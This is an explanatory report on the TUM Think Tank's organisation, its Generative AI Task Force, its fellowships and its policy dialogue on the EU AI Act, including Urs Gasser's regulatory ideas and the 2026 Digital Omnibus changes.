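# The TUM Think Tank's work on generative AI governance and policy dialogue

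## What the TUM Think Tank is and how it is organised

The TUM Think Tank is a unit at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) that brings researchers together with politicians, civil servants, companies and civil society groups to work on the governance of technology. It belongs to the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy (Hochschule für Politik München, HfP), a political science school at TUM, which set it up in 2022. Its two guiding questions are how to design technologies in a democratic, responsible and human-centred way and how to use them for the good of society, according to *TUM Think Tank*, a profile on the website of Agora Verkehrswende, a transport policy organisation that has run webinars with the think tank.

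Besides AI, researchers at the TUM Think Tank have studied public transport fares, quantum computing, virtual reality and teenagers' use of Instagram. The AI work focuses on generative AI and two European laws.

Generative AI systems, such as the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, produce text, images, sound, computer code or other data. The press officer Klaus Becker (2023) used much the same definition when TUM announced its Generative AI Task Force, a group of professors who advise on the technology.

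The EU AI Act is the European Union's law on AI, in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses, sets strict duties for high-risk systems (such as software that screens job applicants) and sets few or no duties for most others. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have separate duties.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on the duties of online platforms, including how they handle illegal content. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create for society, such as the spread of disinformation, and take steps to reduce them.

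### Founding and place in the university

The Bavarian Parliament founded the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy (HfP) in July 1950, at the suggestion of the US occupying power, to give future civil servants a better grounding in democracy and the rule of law. According to the school's own history, it was attached for decades to Munich's other large university, the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität, and became a corporation under public law in 1981. After a change in the law, it moved to TUM in December 2014 and was given the new task of combining political science with technology and the natural sciences. It still has its own statute, although TUM formally awards its degrees. The TUM Think Tank is therefore part of a body with its own legal basis, even though it carries TUM's name.

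TUM itself has seven Schools, a structure it completed in 2023. One of them, the TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology, is the TUM Think Tank's closest partner. The two run a fellowship programme together, and the same man heads both the School and the HfP. The TUM Think Tank also recruits from computing, engineering, medicine and management, and it has helped draft a public engagement strategy for the whole university.

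Before the TUM Think Tank was founded, the Hochschule für Politik München (HfP) already did research and teaching, and many of its professors advised governments. The HfP's annual activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2022*, presents the think tank as the missing third element, active exchange and strategic cooperation with politics, business and society. The reasoning starts from "wicked problems", which are too complex and uncertain for any single discipline or institution to solve, such as climate protection, the energy crisis and digital transformation. On this view, giving a minister a finished study comes too late, so researchers and the people who have to act should work on the problem together from the start and, where possible, try out solutions.

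The practical plan had two pillars. One was applied projects and "labs", and the other was networks, which the team would build through workshops and events. The team moved into its rooms at the HfP in mid-June 2022. By the end of that year it had three projects under way, on social media, transport and quantum technology, and had held two series of talks.

### Who leads it

Urs Gasser is rector of the HfP and dean of the TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology, and he holds TUM's chair for public policy, governance and innovative technology. Markus Siewert, managing director of the TUM Think Tank since April 2022, leads its team. Gasser does not have the title of director there. Gasser's TUM department profile, *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*, still listed him as rector and dean in July 2026, and Siewert's short BST Europe biography, *Markus Siewert*, still listed him as managing director in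 August 2026.

Gasser nonetheless played a large part in the founding. *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*, his entry in TUM's directory of professors, says that he "spearheaded" the TUM Think Tank and launched several of its initiatives, including the task force. Siewert was an internal recruit. According to the Munich School of Politics and Public Policy's *Dr. Markus Siewert*, he worked there as a senior researcher and lecturer in policy analysis from 2019 to 2022, after a doctorate on how US presidents get involved in lawmaking.

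Before coming to Munich, Gasser was executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, Harvard University's research centre on the internet and its regulation, from 2009 to 2021. He was also a professor of practice at Harvard Law School. He remains on the centre's board of directors and is a visiting professor of law at Harvard.

Those years probably explain much about the TUM Think Tank's foreign partners, although that is an inference from the names. Such a range of partners is unusual for a two-year-old unit. The Berkman Klein Center was already working with its social media lab in 2022. In May 2023 the TUM Think Tank helped organise a conference on generative AI at the center, with more than 100 participants from five continents. In the same year, according to the Hochschule für Politik München's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2023*, it joined the Network of Centers for Internet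 and Society, a group of some 50 to 60 research centres and think tanks worldwide. The quantum project has American partners at Yale, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Arizona.

### How it works

The basic form of organisation is the lab, a group of researchers, usually from several disciplines and under one or more professors, who work on a theme for months or years. Many labs belong to a university chair as much as to the TUM Think Tank. The Quantum Social Lab, for example, is a joint initiative with Gasser's chair, and TUM names him as one of the lab's three leaders. Another example is the Content Moderation Lab, which studies how platforms deal with harmful content and what the public thinks of it.

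The labs are meant to produce very different things. The transport project Mobilität.Leben followed the mobility of more than 1,000 people around Munich while Germany tried out a nine-euro monthly ticket for local public transport in the summer of 2022. The researchers combined surveys and interviews with a smartphone app that recorded journeys automatically. Within the year they published five reports and a policy brief and gave them to the city, the transport operators and the relevant Bavarian ministries. The project is the clearest example of the lab model, in which researchers quickly collect data on a policy while it is in force and give the results to a known recipient. The social media lab made a more practical product, InstaClone, an imitation of Instagram that teachers can fully control. Pupils can use it to see how the platform collects and processes data. The developers tested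 it with teachers and turned a first prototype into a usable tool in about a year.

A task force is closer to an advisory panel. Its members are professors from different fields who offer advice and proposals to people who have to decide something soon. The TUM Think Tank has also run a virtual and augmented reality working group for younger researchers. At the end of 2023 the group had 14 doctoral and postdoctoral members and four outside experts, and it took in new members twice a year through an open call. Members could compete for support for a pilot project. The winning team proposed AI avatars, built on large language models, that would explain to users in a virtual world how conversational AI works.

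Fellowships pay for individual projects. The main one, described in TUM's *Friedrich Schiedel Fellowship Program for Technology in Society*, gives doctoral and postdoctoral researchers at TUM up to €20,000 for twelve months. The Public Policy Impact Program supports student groups that want to advise or influence policymakers. It began in 2023 with two groups, and the organisers planned for five in the second round.

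The TUM Think Tank uses workshops to involve people from outside the organisation. According to the researcher Friederike Quint's *Teaching & Workshops*, people from universities, civil society, government and industry met there on 5 and 6 December 2024 to discuss toxic speech online. The partners included the Bavarian justice ministry and the state's media regulator. Participants should leave such a meeting with contacts and ideas to use in their own organisations, which makes its results hard to trace. Other workshops contribute directly to research. In 2023, one team held nine workshops in which more than 170 people aged 11 to 18 drew and discussed their social media routines, so that the researchers could learn how they select and share what appears in their feeds.

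Public events have the widest audience and the least specific purpose, which is to inform people and start a conversation. Eight talks on technology governance in winter 2022/23 drew about 200 guests in total, and a three-part webinar on the nine-euro ticket drew more than 1,000. Researchers have also let visitors try generative AI tools at a festival at the Deutsches Museum, Munich's museum of science and technology.

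According to the Hochschule für Politik München, 85 researchers worked with the TUM Think Tank in 2023, and the think tank co-organised more than 60 public events and internal workshops and hosted 70 other events. Much of the work depends on professors and doctoral students whose main jobs are elsewhere in the university.

### Independence and money

The TUM Think Tank resembles an independent think tank in its name and in some of its output, such as policy briefs, but most of its experts are academics with university posts. An independent think tank usually has its own legal form, such as an association or a foundation, employs its own analysts, decides its own positions and has to find its own money. A lobby group represents members or clients and wants a particular result from lawmakers, whereas professors do not risk losing a client when they tell a ministry something unwelcome. Two professors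 in the same lab can also disagree, so it makes little sense to look for a single TUM Think Tank position on, say, the EU AI Act.

The TUM Think Tank is close to the Bavarian state government, which it sometimes advises. The HfP was created by a Bavarian statute, and the Bavarian Parliament approved the professorships that the HfP used to rebuild itself after 2014. Bavarian ministries are also among the think tank's regular partners. Internal oversight is also close to the leadership. In July 2023 Gasser, as rector, chaired the meeting at which the HfP's advisory board received the annual report and adopted the budget.

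Companies also take part in the TUM Think Tank's work. The partners that the Hochschule für Politik München lists for 2023 include the consulting firm PwC, alongside the German Foreign Office and several Bavarian ministries. The social media lab's network includes representatives of TikTok, Google and YouTube, together with prosecutors, police and regulators. This mixture is deliberate, and it is the main thing a university can offer here, since few other hosts could get a platform, a prosecutor and a victims' organisation to spend a day on the same problem. It also gives companies a chance to make their case to the officials who will apply the law to them, so lobbying can take place at the Think Tank even if the Think Tank itself lobbies for no one. Partners are not necessarily funders, however, and the list does not identify any of these companies as one.

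Public information on the TUM Think Tank's funding is incomplete. According to the 2023 report, several successful applications raised €4.2 million in research money for labs and programmes that year. This figure is not an annual budget, since research grants commonly run for several years and the report does not add the university's own contribution. The report also does not break the sum down by funder, and neither the 2022 nor the 2023 chapter on the TUM Think Tank gives a total budget.

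The funding of individual projects is easier to trace. The federal research ministry funds QuantWorld, a three-year project that is building a learning platform on quantum technology. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, funds the Urban-Digitainability Lab, which the Hochschule für Politik München's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* lists under the political scientist Stefan Wurster, in cooperation with the TUM Think Tank. The Friedrich Schiedel Foundation, which has supported TUM for decades, shares the cost of the fellowships with the university. The TUM Think Tank itself paid for the first social media lab, so it must have some money of its own to distribute.

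### Developments since 2025

More recently, TUM has included the TUM Think Tank in wider plans for knowledge transfer, which means getting research used outside academia. *TUM launches Public Science Lab* (Becker, 2025) announces a new lab that will involve the public in research from the outset, including people who have never had contact with a university. The lab belongs to the School of Social Sciences and Technology and, according to the announcement, will "work closely" with the TUM Think Tank. Its first topics are ecology and sustainable urban development. Early results were unlikely because the founders want to spend time with associations, schools and neighbourhood groups before they decide which questions to study.

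*New program for spin-offs from the social sciences* (Becker, 2026) reported in March 2026 that TUM and the TUM Think Tank would take part in the pilot edition of Catalyst GER, a programme provided by SHAPE Impact Kollektiv, alongside seven other German universities. The programme follows a British model and is for researchers in the social sciences and humanities who want to turn their findings into something people use, such as a company, a consulting service, a training course or a civic initiative. Participants first take an online course on the ways to do this. Teams with a specific project can then apply for workshops, and the most promising team wins an award and intensive support in a third phase.

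The newest addition is the Forum for Freedom and Democracy, a centre for democratic education that TUM (2026) announced in June 2026. The plan included event rooms and workshops in a renovated building on TUM's main campus, supported by a gift from Ingeborg Pohl. On 26 November TUM (2026) announced the launch under a slightly different name, the Forum of Freedom and Democracy. The June plan lists the TUM Think Tank as one of seven units whose expertise the Forum will bring together, along with the HfP and the School of Social Sciences and Technology, but does not give the Think Tank a task of its own.

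## The Generative AI Task Force and its projects

On 19 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Becker announced that the TUM Think Tank was setting up a task force on generative AI. In late March, business leaders and scientists had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. About 3,000 people had signed the letter when TUM reported on it, and they believed AI development was out of control.

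TUM mentioned the proposed pause in the founding announcement but gave the task force a more modest purpose. Its professors would offer guidance to governments, regulators, companies and users, who were finding it hard to make informed decisions about generative AI. TUM could advise a ministry or a local company itself, while a pause would have needed the consent of a few large AI companies, over which the university has little influence.

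The professors planned to quickly develop guidelines and regulatory proposals, run a forum for practical problems and give early warning of new developments in AI, with citizens taking part.

### The members

The co-chairs were Urs Gasser and Enkelejda Kasneci, professor of human-centred technologies for learning. Kasneci, a computer scientist, worked on human-machine interaction at the University of Tübingen before she came to TUM.

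The task force had 18 founding members, including its two chairs. Stephan Günnemann works on machine learning, Alexander Pretschner on software engineering and Daniel Rückert on AI in medicine. Christian Djeffal and Dirk Heckmann are professors of law, and Matthias Grabmair specialises in legal technology. Stephanie Combs is a professor of radiation oncology, and Alena Buyx is a medical ethicist. The others included professors of philosophy, design, business strategy and global health.

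This mix is useful because decisions about generative AI rarely fall within one subject. A hospital that wants a chatbot for patients has to know how often the model makes mistakes, whether it may lawfully process medical data, and whether staff will trust it too much. The weakness is that the members had main jobs elsewhere, as in other TUM Think Tank projects, and the founding announcement mentions no staff or budget for the task force.

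On 30 January 2023, Kasneci and 22 co-authors published *ChatGPT for Good?*, a position paper on language models in education. Five of them, including both chairs, later became founding members of the task force, according to the author list in a TUM news item (2023). TUM added people from other fields to this group, and by June 2023 the task force had about 20 professors.

### Guidelines and regulatory proposals

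Gasser's priority was to develop guidelines and regulatory approaches quickly. He wanted to use the technology's potential for innovation while dealing responsibly with its risks. Speed mattered because the EU was still negotiating the AI Act.

Two months later, Buyx discussed this work in TUM's *ChatGPT in robotoics*, a press release for a robotics fair in Munich. In her view, companies had released an immature technology, so experts now had to hurry to make recommendations for the coming legal rules. She argued that societies have a right to shape the technology because the training data ultimately come from everyone, while companies collected them and built products that will soon be part of everyone's life. This argument supports a right to make rules but gives little help in choosing them. Buyx also discussed benefits, citing American hospitals where supervised chatbots conduct long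 discharge interviews with patients, with time for every question.

These were one member's views. TUM's press releases about the task force mention no guideline or regulatory proposal in its name. The task force "weighs in on policy debates", according to TUM's *AI Governance*, an undated page on the website of Gasser's chair, but the page gives no example. Gasser's proposals for EU policy are easier to find, though he made them as an individual expert.

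The same page also describes advisory work by the chair's team, which assists government agencies in Latin America and Asia and works on AI ethics and regulation with UNESCO, the OECD and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. This work is close to what the task force promised. Since Gasser leads the chair and co-chairs the task force, an outsider can hardly tell the two groups' work apart. Members may also have advised officials in private, which would leave no public document.

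The *TUM AI Strategy*, a plan for teaching, research and administration up to 2030, does not name the task force or the TUM Think Tank among its contributors. It lists contributors by office, including the seven Schools, the data privacy office, the university library and student representatives. Individual members of either group could still have contributed through their Schools or through the Munich Data Science Institute, which is also listed and to which Kasneci belongs.

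### The forum for practical problems

Kasneci wanted a forum where people could explore the practical challenges of generative AI in depth with the task force's experts. The plan was to involve civil society groups, public authorities, companies and students.

According to the page of Gasser's chair, the task force "runs a challenges forum with partners for the private sector". The name suggests that companies bring a problem and professors help them with it, but the page does not describe the procedure or give dates, company names or an example of a problem that the forum solved. Companies may have wanted confidentiality, since getting help with AI often requires a firm to reveal something about its data or weaknesses. But without published cases, other companies cannot learn from the advice and outsiders cannot judge whether it was good.

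On 17–19 May 2023, a month after the task force was founded, members took part in the Harvard conference on generative AI that the TUM Think Tank had helped to organise. According to TUM's *Co-Designing Generative Futures*, the aim was a globally informed conversation about the technology's promise and dangers, since priorities and policy approaches differed widely between countries. The conference gave the new group quick access to foreign experts, but a large three-day event was a poor setting for the detailed problems that Kasneci had in mind.

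### The project with the Bavarian Supreme Audit Office

One project brought the task force together with the Bavarian Supreme Audit Office (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof), which checks how the state of Bavaria spends its money. According to TUM's *Bavaria's administrations on the path to digital transformation*, the TUM Think Tank was "bringing innovative AI solutions" to the office, in collaboration with the task force and the Bavarian Agency for Digital Affairs.

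The Willy Brandt School of Public Policy's *Project Group on digital transformation in the public sector visits byte* describes the agency, known as byte, as Bavaria's central advisory and support unit for digital transformation. The combination of partners was sensible. TUM has not explained how they divided the work, but their usual roles suggest that the audit office could supply the problem, the agency its experience with public administration, and the professors their knowledge of what the models could and could not do.

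The Munich School's website now has only an undated, two-sentence teaser about the project. It omits the task the office wanted to solve, the steps the partners took and whether they built a prototype. TUM's news pages have no follow-up.

The audit office later advertised in the Bayerische Staatszeitung, a weekly newspaper on Bavarian politics and administration, for an auditor of IT systems, with applications due by 30 April 2026. The auditor would design and carry out audits, write up the results and correspond with the authorities under audit. A language model could plausibly help with much of this, for example by searching long files or drafting letters. According to the advertisement, the office already uses tools such as AI and Power BI, a Microsoft program for analysing data, in its daily work. Nothing in the advertisement connects this use of AI with TUM, and many authorities adopted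 AI tools in those years without a university's help.

To show that the project had an effect, TUM or the audit office would at least have to describe the tool publicly and say whether auditors kept using it. Error figures would matter even more, because an auditor who relies on an invented number could wrongly accuse another authority of wasting money.

### Early warning with citizens

The task force also promised to alert people early to developments in AI that might be imminent. The professors wanted to study both the technologies and how people see and use them, so the TUM Think Tank was developing formats for citizens to take part in. This makes sense because engineers can often predict what a system will be able to do but are less good at predicting what people will use it for.

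No forecast or citizens' panel from the task force appears in TUM's announcements. The closest match is the event at the Deutsches Museum where visitors tried out generative AI tools, but it introduced them to existing technology, while the plan was to look ahead.

The later Public Science Lab, in TUM's Department of Science, Technology and Society (TUM, 2025), did not take over the plan either, since its first topics were not about AI.

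### Education

The task force members' most substantial public work is on education, although the main publication came before the task force existed. When ChatGPT appeared, many teachers feared that pupils would use it to cheat, and New York's school district banned it. *ChatGPT for Good?*, a paper by researchers from TUM and Munich's Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität, also describes many opportunities for education. In an interview, *Position paper on ChatGPT outlines opportunities for schools and universities* (2023), Kasneci called the ban the wrong approach and "the easy way out", and explained how language models could help learners and make teachers' work easier.

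The task force returned to the subject in a five-minute interview with Stephan Krusche, a TUM professor who co-wrote the paper but was not a founding member of the task force. *Generative AI Taskforce* (Garcia, 2024) summarised the interview on 15 January 2024. Krusche talked about plans to build Iris, an AI tutor, into the learning platform Artemis. Iris would answer students' questions quickly, give them feedback and generate learning material. Krusche expected this to reduce lecturers' workload considerably without making the teaching worse.

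That was a forecast, and the summary contains no measurements from courses. A fair test would need to measure learning as well as workload, because a tutor that answers every question immediately may save the lecturer time and please students but leave them less able to solve problems alone.

Krusche also described a privacy problem. A university can run an open-source model on its own computers, so students' questions never leave the university, but questions put to a proprietary model usually go to the company that provides it. Open-source models were clearly worse at the time, so lecturers could not easily get both good answers and data protection. The audit office would have faced much the same choice with its confidential files.

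The interview also covered the ethics of using generative AI in teaching and the need for guidelines that students and professors write together. Student representatives helped write the *TUM AI Strategy*, which partly meets this need. Under the strategy, lecturers decide case by case whether students may use AI in an exam, and TUM is developing a traffic light system to help lecturers decide and make the rules clear to students. The strategy also includes plans for bots that answer routine questions in discussion forums and for semi-automatic feedback on coursework. These plans resemble Krusche's, but this is weak evidence of influence because many universities were considering the same uses.

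### The Friedrich Schiedel Fellowship

The Friedrich Schiedel Fellowship for Technology in Society is separate from the task force, but it pays younger researchers to carry out AI projects, some of them under task force members. In one round, each fellow received the full €20,000, according to TUM's *Iris Schüller und Kathrin Schmalzl für Friedrich Schiedel Fellowship ernannt*. Kathrin Schmalzl's project used AI to analyse children's posture.

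Applicants must be doctoral students who expect to submit their dissertation within a year, or postdocs who finished their doctorate in the last three years. They need the support of two TUM professors, one from the School of Social Sciences and Technology and one from another School. The TUM Think Tank's appointment committee chooses fellows based on the quality and originality of the proposal, the applicant's academic record and the project's possible effect on society. In one call, TUM also asked applicants to explain how they would turn their project into concrete recommendations and help put them into practice.

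For the third round, which had a deadline of 31 January 2026, TUM added focus topics to the open call, such as trust in institutions and the fair design of technology. Fellows also get desks at the TUM Think Tank and advice on applying for further grants.

TUM's *Friedrich Schiedel Fellows* lists nine projects from 2024, most of them about AI. Founding members of the task force sponsored three of the nine. Task force members Enkelejda Kasneci and Gjergji Kasneci both supported Efe Bozkir, who planned to study privacy in virtual worlds where users talk to characters that run on large language models. Bozkir wanted to find out what worries users and how easily such a system could infer sensitive facts about them. The results were meant to help designers ask for consent in a way users understand.

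Chiara Ullstein's project was about conformity assessment, the procedure by which providers of high-risk AI systems must show that their system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act before they sell it. Ullstein planned to examine what companies could reuse from their experience with the EU's data protection law. She would then develop and evaluate a method for involving other people in the assessment, such as those affected by the system. They may notice a risk of discrimination that the developers have overlooked. She intended to produce a guideline for development teams.

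Franziska Poszler proposed a play based on interviews and user studies she would conduct on how AI systems affect ethical decisions. She would discuss the performance with the audience, and their views on what such systems should and should not do would then go back to researchers. Of these projects, hers came closest to the citizen participation the task force had promised.

TUM's descriptions of the projects cover aims and methods but not findings. *Short pitches of the Friedrich Schiedel Fellows*, from TUM's institute for AI ethics (IEAI), links to videos in which fellows present their plans. The 2024 projects had twelve-month grants, so they should have ended by now, and the fellows may well have published results in journals. TUM's list of fellows does not identify any such results as coming from the programme, so a ministry or company that wanted Ullstein's guideline would have to search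 for it elsewhere.

### Whether the task force is still active

The task force's last dated output is the Krusche interview of January 2024. The last dated event connected with it is a visit on 6 February 2024 by the Bavarian science minister, Markus Blume, who discussed the task force with the TUM Think Tank's leaders, according to TUM. The project with the audit office could be more recent.

The web page of Gasser's chair still describes the task force in the present tense and lists the chair's work on AI governance as "ongoing". Such pages often go unchanged for years, so this is weak evidence that the professors still meet. There is no dated sign of activity in 2026 and no announcement that the task force has ended.

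## Exchange with German and EU policymakers on AI law

The task force published no regulatory proposals of its own. The closest thing to a programme for AI law from the TUM Think Tank's circle is Urs Gasser's own writing, often done with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who teaches internet governance and regulation at Oxford. Gasser writes as a professor, and neither of them presents these ideas as a position of the TUM Think Tank.

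### Three ideas for generative AI

Gasser put forward three ideas at a panel discussion on developing generative AI sustainably and democratically. TUM's summary, *Three ideas to adress challenges of generative AI*, is undated, but it mentions firms calling for a moratorium, so the panel probably took place in 2023.

The first idea was a series of EU "Grand Challenges", competitions for uses of generative AI that strengthen democracy. Policy focused on developers and their tools, and Gasser wanted to reward good uses as well. An independently administered innovation fund would pay for the competitions. Tech firms would contribute to it voluntarily, starting with those that had called for the moratorium, or governments would tax them. His model for voluntary giving was Migros, a Swiss retailer that spends 1% of its turnover on culture. Open-source projects and communities such as Wikipedia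 would lead the work with universities.

Funding is the weak point. Migros is a cooperative, whereas most AI companies answer to investors, and a company that pays while its rivals do not is worse off. A tax would solve this, but EU-wide taxes need the agreement of every member state. Gasser left open both voluntary contributions and a tax. Independent administration addresses a different concern, that donors would choose who receives the money.

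Gasser's second idea was to give government innovation labs more money and a wider mandate. They would test AI that helps people deal with the state, for example by explaining a policy or making it easier to get legal help. He reasoned that trust depends on these daily contacts as well as on what people read during elections. But a chatbot that gives someone the wrong deadline for an appeal would damage the trust it was supposed to build. Small trials are a reasonable way to limit this risk if the labs publish their failures. That step is easily missed, and the Bavarian Supreme Audit Office project, for example, has no published results.

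The third idea came from cybersecurity, where computer emergency response teams (CERTs) warn one another about attacks and help with repairs. Gasser wanted a similar network against AI-generated disinformation, with media experts from the public and private sectors, real-time alerts and coordinated responses. University alliances and existing AI observatories, such as the OECD's, could support it at the start. He also wanted the AI Act to allow access to data, models and their parameters, as the DSA does for platform data.

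The comparison with CERTs is weakest in deciding what counts as an attack. Security engineers can usually agree that an intruder has broken into a server, but people disagree much more about whether a political claim is false or merely unwelcome. Public officials in this network would help to decide. Mixed membership makes it harder for one government to control the alerts, but Gasser's outline has no appeal procedure and no limit on what the network may flag. A narrower version limited to fake accounts and forged recordings would avoid much of the problem. The AI Act adopted in 2024 lets the Commission examine general-purpose models but gives outside researchers no right of access comparable to the one in the DSA.

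### The case for rules that can change

When the European Parliament adopted its version of the draft AI Act in 2023, Gasser (2023) welcomed it in *An EU landmark for AI governance*, an editorial for the journal *Science*. He called it the most ambitious framework to date and advised AI researchers to "brace for impact".

A year later he was more interested in the limits of any single law. In *Governing AI With Intelligence*, a 2024 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he described the Act as a leading example of a "horizontal" law, which covers most uses of AI instead of one industry at a time. He argued that other countries could not copy it wholesale because AI rules depend on a country's existing laws, institutions and values.

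In the essay, Gasser mainly recommended "tentative governance", in which lawmakers write rules that they can easily update or revoke and allow controlled experiments where some rules do not apply. He reasoned that there is little evidence about which interventions produce which results. He also wanted different legal systems to share components, such as methods of risk assessment, without becoming identical, and governments to pay for training and technical help, since a hospital or a bank has to turn abstract duties into practice.

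This leads him to oppose early international harmonisation. In *On the Shoulders of Others*, Gasser and Mayer-Schonberger argue that common rules make sense once regulators know what they want and how to get it. Before then, common rules can produce "regulatory lock-in", where everyone is stuck with a rule that works badly or serves the wrong goal.

Gasser (2024), in *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation*, an essay for Foreign Policy, conceded that diverse rules raise transaction costs. A company that sells in thirty countries may need thirty legal analyses, and small companies can least afford them. Gasser nevertheless called the warnings made on consumers' behalf "a bit self-serving" and analytically flawed, and defended experimentation on condition that regulators learn from one another. His argument depends largely on that condition, because if regulators do not compare results, companies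 pay to comply with diverse rules without anyone learning from them.

*Guardrails* (Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger, 2024) applies similar thinking to human decisions in general. The book uses the word for all outside influences on a decision, including information, social norms, laws and, increasingly, technology. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, who reviewed it for Science, had expected it to deal partly with the limits that companies build into chatbots, but found that this was not its topic. In a blog post also titled *Guardrails*, Bryson (2024) explains the book's argument that a guardrail differs from a wall because people can climb over it or move it. Good guardrails leave people able to act, have legitimate roots in society and help society learn. She concludes that it is "a very bad thing" when companies, and sometimes governments, write limits into inflexible software.

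The book also covers cases where AI makes the decision. Kirkus Reviews (2023) cites an algorithm that rejected mortgage applications because the applicants were Black. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger want ample human oversight and designers who can explain what such a system does.

The book does not offer a rule that an official could write down. Kirkus Reviews found it dense and academic, and warned that readers looking for a one-size-fits-all model would be disappointed. The omission is deliberate, because a fixed model would contradict the book's case for adaptation, but it limits the book's use in lawmaking. For example, people drafting the AI Act had to decide whether software that screens job applicants is high-risk, and a general preference for learning does not answer that question.

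In February 2026, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) wrote in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that AI may require governments to restructure their regulatory institutions so that these can constantly observe, learn and adjust. Companies have good reason to be nervous about this, because they design products years ahead and need to know which rules will apply. Rules that officials can easily revise are also easier for lobbyists to weaken.

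### The series "Comparing Notes on Trustworthy AI"

In 2024 the TUM Think Tank helped run three evening events in Munich for people who had to apply the AI Act. Its partners were the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a research centre; the non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe; and the Liquid Legal Institute, an association that works on the future of legal work. Benjamin Lange, who leads a junior research group at MCML, organised the series.

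The first session, on 2 May, was about how to navigate the Act. According to MCML's *Part 1* (2024), it covered the German public sector and companies in Austria. The speakers were Anita Klingel of PD, a consultancy that advises public bodies; Florian Schäfer of the Austrian Economic Chamber; and Till Klein, head of trustworthy AI at appliedAI.

The TUM Think Tank hosted the second session, on the main legal challenges, on 18 June. MCML's *Part 2* (2024) lists four speakers with deliberately different points of view. Martina Seidl of the security technology company Giesecke+Devrient spoke for industry, Marieke Merkle of Noerr for law firms, and TUM professor Boris Paal for academia. Sebastian Dötterl of the Bavarian justice ministry spoke for the public sector and the justice system, making this session the series' clearest direct exchange with a government official.

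The subject on 9 July was whether ethics can ensure trustworthy AI. According to MCML's *Comparing Notes on Trustworthy AI* (2024), three ethics researchers and practitioners were to discuss how far their field had come in defining the term, how to share their research outside universities and what work ethicists might do in future.

The organisers' announcements list topics and speakers but include no minutes or recommendations. The European Parliament had already approved the final text of the AI Act in March 2024, so the speakers could help people comply with the law but had almost no chance to change it.

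The series continued in 2025 under the Bavarian AI Act Accelerator, with a new focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with some independence. In July, speakers from BMW, Google DeepMind, the legal AI company Noxtua and elsewhere discussed agents at work (MCML, *Part 3*, 2025). The TUM Think Tank was again a partner in the September session, which covered how to stop agents from manipulating their users and how to govern an agent that serves one person but affects many others. All three speakers in September were professors (MCML, *Part 4*, 2025), and neither programme included a speaker from a government.

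### Where those problems stand after the Digital Omnibus

The law these practitioners were preparing for has since changed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The following dates come from the regulation and from *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an overview by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

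| Date | What applies from then | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; duty to promote staff's AI literacy | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including most transparency duties | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent | New rule |
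| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education, policing and the courts | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 |

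Public authorities, the subject of the first session, have gained time, because high-risk systems made for them have until August 2030 to comply if they were on the market before the new rules apply. Employers must still support staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they reach any particular level of knowledge.

Authorities and companies may still not know whom to ask. Member states had to designate their supervisory authorities by August 2025, but in summer 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that only a few had told the Commission who their single point of contact was. The Forum did not name Germany or Austria among them.

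Industry now has some of the legal clarity it lacked in 2024. A component that only makes a product more convenient or efficient has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. Machinery now falls mainly under its own safety law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million can use simpler technical documentation.

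For lawyers, the hardest question is often whether a system is high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026, and the final version is due by August 2027, which may leave companies only four months before the first high-risk rules apply. The technical standards that would turn the Act's requirements into engineering practice are also late, so the third session's question of what "trustworthy" means in practice remains partly open.

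The Omnibus adds little on agents. It includes "agentic AI" in a new list of codes for the bodies that check high-risk systems, but the code gives no guidance on preventing manipulation.

The Omnibus is also a fair test of Gasser's case for adaptable rules. In a May 2026 review, the Commission identified a possible gap concerning AI-generated sexual images, and lawmakers closed it with the new ban, which is the kind of correction he recommends. The postponement is harder to count as learning. The EU delayed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready, and regulators cannot learn much from the rules before they apply.

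### Kai Zenner and the European Parliament

Kai Zenner, a fellow of the TUM Think Tank, is its closest personal link to the making of the AI Act. He runs the office of Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, and advises him on digital policy. Tech Policy Press' *Kai Zenner* describes him as involved in the AI Act negotiations "on a technical level", where staff work through the wording before politicians settle the main disputes. He has also belonged to expert groups at the OECD, the World Economic Forum and the United Nations.

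Zenner defends the Act without idealizing it. In August 2024 he told the law firm Simmons & Simmons that it was "no regulatory monster" and rested on substantial expert preparation, according to the firm's *EU AI Act* (2024). A year later he was franker about the politics, saying in an interview for GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*, "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law." Some of Europe's largest companies were complaining that the rollout was too fast and too rigid. Zenner acknowledged growing pains but said lawmakers had designed the Act to evolve.

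Zenner also wants to change how the EU makes laws. In *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, his slides for a talk at the European Court of Auditors, he says he is pushing for reforms inside the Parliament and a return to "Better Regulation", the EU's programme for basing laws on evidence and keeping burdens low. He co-wrote the chapter on definitions in a guide to the AI Act by Schwartmann, Kurth and colleagues.

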